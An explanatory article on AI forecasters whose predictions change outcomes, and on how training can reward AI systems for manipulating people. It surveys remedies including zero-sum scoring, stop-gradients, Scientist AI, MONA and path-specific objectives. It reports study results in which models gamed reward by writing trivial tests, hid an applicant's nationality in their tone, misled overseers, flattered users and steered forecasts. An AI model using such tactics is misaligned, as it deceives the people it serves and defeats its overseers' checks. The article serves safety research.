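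Hudson tested the method on neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences used the forecasts to choose an action. To encourage steering, Hudson let the training calculation include each forecast's effect on that choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the decision-maker's benefit soon levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy improved and the benefit kept rising. These results support the theorem, but Hudson has not tested the method on real decisions.

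### Two forecasters and a crowd

Hudson's theorem does not cover forecasts that depositors read and react to directly, but a small calculation suggests competition can still help. Suppose a newspaper prints two forecasts, and the bank's chance of failing is 0.45 plus 0.25 times their average. Each forecaster earns its own quadratic score minus its rival's.

If both forecasters publish 60 per cent, both are right and score zero. If only one moves to 65 per cent, the average forecast rises to 62.5 per cent and the true chance to 60.625 per cent. The forecaster that moved loses 0.001875 because it is now further from the truth than its rival. A forecaster with no rival would have gained 0.00125 from the same move. The two also can't gain by exaggerating together, because their scores still add up to zero.

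Competition is less reassuring when there are several fixed points. In the earlier newspaper example, a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would come true. Suppose readers react to the average of two forecasts. If both forecasters publish 90 per cent, one that changes its forecast slightly loses points. But if one drops to 20 per cent, the average falls to 55 and the true chance of a run falls to about 54. Both forecasts are then badly wrong, but 90 is slightly worse than 20, so the forecaster that moved wins. If both start at 10 per cent, no change of any size lets either forecaster win.

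Two forecasters that consider every possible move would therefore settle on 10 per cent, while two that learn by small steps could stay at 90. The first pair reaches the better result for the bank only by luck. If the middle fixed point were 40 per cent instead of 60, with the same curve reversed, that pair would settle on 90. Competition removes the reward for making the bank predictable, but it does not ensure the better outcome for people.

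### Cutting the link during training

Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes already leaves out the forecaster's influence on those outcomes. That influence can enter the calculation if developers train the forecaster inside a simulation of how readers react, because the gradient will then include how the forecast changes the score through the simulated readers' reactions.

A stop-gradient blocks that path. It is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating how to change the model. If developers apply it to the bank's chance of failing, training settles at the honest forecast of 60 per cent instead of 65. The forecast still affects the simulated depositors, but the calculation leaves out that effect.

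Hudson compared this approach with zero-sum scoring on networks that had already learned to steer. Competition between two identical forecasts had almost the same effect as cutting the link, as expected, because the calculations are nearly identical. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed the steering faster and more completely. Hudson speculates that the differences helped by creating an incentive to get the more accurate forecast's preferred action tested.

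A stop-gradient blocks only the path where developers put it. It doesn't help if they later choose between versions of the model by their real-world results, or if the finished system compares possible answers and picks the one it expects to score best. As with retraining, the starting point can still determine which of several fixed points the model reaches.

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which targets influence that carries over from one step to the next. Several learners run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and regularly swap copies. If a news recommender drives away unpredictable readers, the more predictable readers who remain go to another learner after the swap. The method worked in their simple tests but not in their simulated recommender, possibly because learners that behave alike leave each other similar audiences, so swapping changes little.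 Context swapping would not help with the bank forecast, because that forecast changes the outcome it is scored on.

Developers can also test for steering directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model favours simple experiments, it may be choosing ones whose results are easy to predict. But it might instead expect people to prefer simple experiments, so the test needs a comparison in which the model believes that nobody will see its answer.

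### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues suggested in their 2025 paper that an AI forecaster could predict events as though it had no effect on the world. In the bank example, this gives 50 per cent, the same answer as the counterfactual oracle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Yoshua Bengio, Oliver Richardson and others published in July 2026, develops the idea differently. Its predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

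The Scientist AI design separates the predictor, which estimates probabilities, from the scaffold, the program code that decides what to publish. The first step is to prepare the predictor's training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts, and almost everything else goes in as a record that somebody said something. If a bank's chairman calls the bank sound, the data record that he said so, and the predictor must estimate separately whether the bank is sound. The team hopes that the predictor will learn to explain people's goals and deceptions without imitating them.

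The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from giving many possible explanations of the world an initial weight each, then shifting weight towards those that fit the data better. The initial weights and the data determine the right answer to each question, so the answer does not depend on what anyone would like to happen.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual or expected effects of its published answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on the results of live forecasts, and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. Developers may include later events in a future predictor's training data, but only as ordinary records to be explained.

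The team also gives a mathematical version of this rule. If two futures follow the same past and were equally likely under the initial weights, swapping them throughout should leave training the same except that the two futures are exchanged. Training that favoured one of them would fail this test.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast that gives an upward move a probability between 25 and 75 per cent makes itself true. An ordinary forecaster could choose forecasts that steer the number towards 5. A consequence-invariant predictor could not, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards minus 5, but it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The team does not analyse how many such symmetries real questions have. A bank's failure is hardly a mirror image of its survival, so the symmetry gives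 little direct protection in that case.

### Forecasting the effect of a forecast

Scientist AI treats a published forecast as an intervention, a value set from outside, rather than as evidence. A depositor who sees that a careful forecaster has published 90 per cent can infer that the bank was probably already weak. If someone simply sets the published figure to 90 per cent, she learns nothing from it about the bank's past, but it may still cause a run.

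The predictor answers questions like "How likely is the bank to fail if the scaffold publishes p?" In the bank example, the answer is 50 per cent if the published figure is 20 per cent, 60 per cent if it is 60 per cent, and 67.5 per cent if it is 90 per cent. Each question has one answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. During training, a barrier such as a stop-gradient keeps the predicted effects of a forecast from changing the forecast.

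The scaffold then looks for a figure that matches the predictor's answer, which here is 60 per cent. This figure stays accurate when people read it, unlike the counterfactual oracle's 50 per cent. If several figures match, the scaffold must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If no figure matches, it can publish one that comes close.

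The scaffold also has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to compare the risk of harm from publishing a forecast with the risk from staying silent. Suppose the designers list a bank failure as a harm and allow a forecast to raise its odds by at most a quarter. Publishing a forecast of 60 per cent raises the chance of failure from 50 to 60 per cent, which raises the odds by half, so the guardrail would withhold it. The team assumes that silence is safe and says that cases where it isn't need separate analysis. Bank forecasts may be such a case, since a forecaster that stays silent only about fragile banks reveals to depositors which banks are fragile.

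### What the safety bound proves

The paper's main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. The upper limit is the product of two quantities. The first is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error, taken at the error level where that share is largest. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase the share at any error level. For example, if the share were at most one in a billion and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

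The proof takes a few lines of algebra if training can increase the share only by a limited factor. It is harder to show that both quantities are small, and nobody can yet calculate either. The team argues that both should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors and training never rewards that coordination. In its example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each error independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000.

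The team says that this calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause, and a predictor that misunderstood one kind of emotional dependence might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. The argument also fits less well when a single mistaken prediction could cause the harm. For example, one prominent forecast could be enough to start a bank run.

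The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, attacks through hostile queries, or rigged initial weights or data. It applies only to a single predictor, not to several that react to one another's forecasts or to agents built on top of one. The team must also assume that the guardrail would work well enough with a perfect predictor, because many individually acceptable forecasts could add up to serious harm.

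Much of the system exists only as a specification. The paper lists what the data preparation must achieve but gives no complete method, and it reports no experiments with a trained predictor. Its accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. The team has not worked out exactly how the ban on rewarding consequences relates to the mathematical swapping test, and it says the test would be difficult to apply using only a predictor's answers. Failing to find dangerous predictors would not prove that they are rare, though a search could show that they are more common than the team expects.

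### Who chooses between forecasts that would come true?

Scientist AI moves the choice between fixed points from the predictor to rules that people can read. Whether this gives people control over the outcome depends on the rules. A rule to publish the figure with the best expected score would bring back the original incentive. In the newspaper example, a rule to minimise the predicted chance of a bank run would choose 10 per cent, which is still steering, but towards a goal that somebody wrote down and can be asked to defend.

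A rule that sounds purely technical can still determine what happens. In the earlier Covid-19 example, where no forecast is right, a forecaster required to publish the figure closest to the outcome it produces would choose 50 per cent over 51. That forecast would be one point more accurate, but it would prevent social distancing and allow the wave to happen.

The designers could try to avoid choosing a single figure by publishing a range, such as 50 to 60 per cent for the bank. The range would run from the chance if no forecast were published to the figure that stays true once people read it. A fixed formula for the range would leave the system no choice to exploit. But readers would react to the range too, so the people who wrote the formula would have decided how to influence them, though without knowing which bank it would affect.

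A rule that minimises predicted harm can also favour messages whose risk the predictor underestimates, especially if the scaffold chooses the wording and timing of a forecast as well as the figure. Suppose the scaffold compares 1,000 possible messages, each with a true 5 per cent risk of harm, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by one percentage point. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest estimate will be about 1.8 per cent. The scaffold will pick that message, and a guardrail set at 2 per cent will let it through. This can happen even if the predictor is not trying to deceive anyone.

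A supervisor could choose among three possible figures for one important bank herself, as in the earlier example of the oracle. Nobody could do this for every forecast from a service that publishes millions a day. People's control would then depend on how well they had written the rule for choosing forecasts and how often they checked the results.

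## Why manipulation in pursuit of a goal remains unsolved

Developers can stop rewarding a forecaster for influencing its readers by grading it only on answers that nobody reads. They can't do this with a tutor, a news feed or an agent that has to win a shareholders' vote, because these systems exist to have some effect on people. The argument that such systems will keep learning to manipulate people has four premises:

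1. The system's objective depends on what people believe, want or do.
2. The system can affect what they believe, want or do.
3. Training favours whatever raises the objective.
4. Nobody can yet specify which ways of affecting people are allowed.

If all four premises are true, training will reward some kinds of influence that people would object to. Developers can't prevent this just by writing a better objective, because they would need the missing specification to write it. The argument doesn't show that every such system manipulates people, since a system may never find the behaviour or may gain too little from it. But a general remedy must make at least one premise false, and the attempts so far either can be circumvented or make the system less useful.

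### Shorter horizons

One way to limit a system's influence is to shorten the horizon over which it adds up rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why this helps with some kinds of influence and not others. If it takes ten conversations to talk somebody into a new belief, a system trained on five at a time can't learn that doing so increases its reward. Other influence is possible within a short horizon but doesn't earn enough reward to be worthwhile, as with the posts about a local feud, which overtook ordinary posts only at the sixth showing. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets the next click but gradually loses the reader's trust, so a feed trained to maximize only the next click will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

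*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short horizon but relies on an overseer for foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises r + V, where r is the immediate reward and V is the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA replaces V with A, an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

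A team at Google DeepMind tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward first for correct tests and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it earned high reward even though its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

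In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to encode the nationality in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't do this, and its score levelled off at roughly the highest score possible without knowing the nationality.

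In both tasks, the AI cheated in two steps, first setting up the cheat and then collecting the reward. The feud posts work the same way. If an editor scored each post by how much good it would do the user, a feed trained with MONA would gain nothing from showing the first feud post, because the later clicks would not count towards its score.

But the editor has to judge the post itself rather than its results. An editor who accurately predicted clicks would approve the feud posts, because they lead to 15 clicks instead of 10. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem when they based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summary, and the cheating returned.

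The paper proves that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards. But because the overseer judges a plan by how it looks, the system can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or inventing a rival bidder just before a vote.

MONA also reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. An AI tutor trained with MONA would likewise miss a teaching method that worked for reasons no teacher could see. In a simple grid world, the researchers also found that agents with less accurate overseers needed longer horizons to do the task well. Longer horizons made cheating more likely, though some intermediate length usually gave good results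 without cheating. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

### Ignoring gains that pass through a person

Another approach changes which gains count towards an action's score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They then score each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else responded to the action actually taken.

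In one toy example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes him into a river and collects the 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he would stay where he was even if pushed, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path, because the way is already clear when it calculates its reward.

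In the feud example, this method would score each post by how likely the user would have been to click on it before the feed changed her. Twenty feud posts would count as 6 clicks and twenty ordinary posts as 10, so converting her would not raise the feed's score.

The same rule would stop an AI tutor from teaching. Suppose a pupil answers 40 per cent of questions correctly, and a lesson that takes as long as two questions would raise this to 80 per cent. In a session with time for 12 questions, a tutor that only asks questions gets 4.8 correct answers on average, and one that teaches first gets 8. If the developers protect the pupil's knowledge, the ten questions after the lesson are scored as if she still got 40 per cent right. Teaching then scores 4, which is less than 4.8, so the tutor skips the lesson.

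The developers could protect only a student's confidence or her reasons for studying, but they would have to decide which changes a tutor may aim at. A doctor's assistant that helps people stop smoking, for example, is meant to change their desire to smoke. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision, and the method still depends on someone making it.

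The score is also hard to calculate because nobody can observe how a user would have behaved if she had seen the feud posts and remained unchanged. Experiments alone can't measure such effects beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, protecting readers' interests but not their loyalty to the site. Interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because even random recommendations changed them in this simulation. Removing the incentive to manipulate is therefore enough only if what is being protected is "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides, but say that stability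 is hard to prove.

### Penalties for moving people

Developers can also penalise a system for changing people, which requires a baseline to measure the change from. Carroll and colleagues tried two baselines in their simulated feeds, the user's starting tastes and the tastes she would have developed from seeing random posts. They then trained a feed to choose posts that suited both of these and her tastes at the time.

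| How the chosen posts are valued | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised feed lost about 30 per cent of its engagement and chose posts that users would also have valued without its influence. These results come from training directly on the simulated users. With real people, developers would have to train on a model of the users, which can be wrong. When Carroll and colleagues trained a feed this way on engagement alone, the model estimated its total across the three measures at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still correctly ranked the penalised feed higher.

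But with either baseline, the penalty is the same for a good argument and a lie that shift opinion equally. Suppose a voter's support for a new tax is 50 on a 100-point scale and would have reached 60 by election day without the feed. A well-argued article would raise it to 75, and so would an invented story. Both move her 25 points from where she started and 15 points from where she would have been, so a penalty large enough to stop the invented story would also stop the good article.

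The "natural" course, meaning how people would have changed without the system, may not be worth protecting. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises the case where people would have become more polarised. A penalty for changing that course would then count against a feed that prevented the polarisation. The paper also points out that a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

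A stricter rule would forbid any departure from the natural course. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also considers this rule, and in most of its examples the best policy the rule allows is for the system to do nothing.

### Asking people afterwards

If distance can't distinguish a good argument from a lie, the person being influenced might be able to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking users beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a site next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. It warns that some answers would conflict with the site's interests.

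People catch some deception when they judge an answer after seeing its outcome. For example, a traveller whose chatbot falsely said it had booked her ticket will find out at the airport. *MONA* notes that Liang and others proposed in 2025 to reduce flattery by showing raters the simulated outcome of an answer before they judge it.

This fails when the influence has changed the outcome. A depositor who withdrew her money after reading a self-fulfilling forecast will be glad she read it, because the bank did fail. She can't see that the bank would have survived if nobody had published the forecast.

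It also fails when the influence has changed the person judging it. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a value. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can influence. In one of their examples, a feed can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Each showing is worth −100 to Bob as he is now and +100 to him as a believer. Suppose the feed makes five recommendations, and showing no conspiracy theories is worth zero to him in either state.

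| Whose judgement counts | Conspiracy theories every time | None |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is before each showing | −100 + 400 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 | 0 |

If the feed's score depends on Bob's judgement at the end, it scores highest by converting him, because he then approves. Limiting the feed to planning one step ahead wouldn't prevent this, since a single showing is worth +100 to Bob once it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this case, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

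Letting the earlier Bob decide also causes problems. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the feed first learns his preferences, it will try to keep him believing them and to pull him back if he begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An assistant that served his present ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

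We also can't tell from the numbers alone which self is right. If Bob were instead a boy who hates reading but would love it if a tutor kept giving him books, the table could be exactly the same, yet many people would want the tutor to persist. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing only the story can make the influence seem desirable.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgements should count when an AI can change them. It finds that each rule either allows influence that seems wrong or can be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every state of mind the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. A tutor following this rule could teach a pupil who would favour learning at every stage, but couldn't give a reluctant one any books.

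Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly how people change and what their earlier and later selves want, so better data would not remove the disagreement between those selves. They chose simple examples to prove that each rule can fail, so the examples don't show how often such disagreements happen. Someone who asks for help to learn Spanish or give up smoking will probably approve of the change both before and after it. Asking people later is still useful if developers treat regret as evidence against the system but don't treat approval as proof that it did nothing wrong.

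### Reasons for optimism

Perhaps nobody needs a complete definition. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes should count. Societies also combine their members' preferences, even though mathematicians have proved that no method is perfect.

Financial regulation is a similar example. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, regulators generally treat market manipulation as behaviour that gives a false impression of supply and demand. American law requires intent, but British law does not. Regulators apply these rules even though nobody has given a consistent reason why some trading practices are legal and others aren't.

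Training is more likely than most people are to expose gaps in a definition of manipulation, because it tries many variations and keeps whatever scores well. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about bookings, their chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling. An imperfect definition may therefore be good enough for judging a finished system but not for training one.

The same applies to better detection. *MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. But its loan experiment is only limited evidence for this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor's penalty may not have caused the concealment.

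Detection also requires agreement about what to look for. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia that March. They conclude that organisations need explicit criteria for when an agent's behaviour becomes harmful, including through manipulation, before they can measure whether it complies with the rules. They call setting such boundaries "a substantial challenge", partly because agents behave differently when they use tools or work with other agents. This is expert opinion, not an experimental result, but it suggests that the missing definition is also a practical problem for people who run these systems.

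A third possibility is to train models to be honest. Honesty is easier to specify than legitimate influence because it depends on whether a model's statements match its own estimates, not on how a person ought to change. An honest model couldn't invent a rival bidder or publish a forecast of 90 per cent when its estimate was 5 per cent. Developers could reward honesty on questions whose answers they know and hope that it carries over to questions they can't check. Jenkins and colleagues propose related research on agents that can report their own part in a failure.

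Honesty that a model learns in training may not carry over to other situations. The standard safety examples that Williams and colleagues added to their chatbot's training did not stop it from giving harmful advice in therapy conversations. On questions without known answers, somebody has to judge whether the model was honest, so the model can be rewarded for only seeming honest. *MONA* adds that if developers give a model a character of its own, it may cheat in ways that its training did not directly encourage. An honest character could equally lead a model to refuse to cheat even when cheating would be rewarded.

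Honesty training would prevent manipulation that depends on false statements, which would make the missing definition less important. But true statements can also steer people, as when the oracle chose between two forecasts that would both have come true. Developers would still have to decide which true statements a system may choose for their effect on people.

### What would show progress

To test a definition of manipulation, researchers should grade a model by a different definition from the one they used to train it. One panel, including people with different politics, could define manipulation for the training, and a second could judge whole conversations by its own definition. If both panels found less manipulation than before, the model would have learned something broader than the first panel's rules. If only the first panel did, the model would probably have learned to work around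 those rules.

To test MONA, researchers could train one AI tutor on teachers' approval of each step and another on exam results, then compare how much real pupils learned. They could also ask other teachers to spend much longer checking a sample of the approved steps. If pupils learned almost as much from the first tutor and the second group of teachers rarely overturned an approval, both the loss of performance and the risk of misleading the overseer would look manageable.

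The proposed walking experiment could also test a forecaster's honesty. Suppose the experiment produced a forecaster that had learned to discourage volunteers because this made them easier to predict. Researchers could give it honesty training on unrelated subjects, then ask how likely it would have thought a volunteer was to finish the walk if the volunteer were never going to read its message. They could check its answers against how often similar volunteers finished without receiving a message. If the answers were accurate and the forecaster admitted that its messages had lowered volunteers' chances, its honesty would have carried over to the influence that its original training had rewarded.
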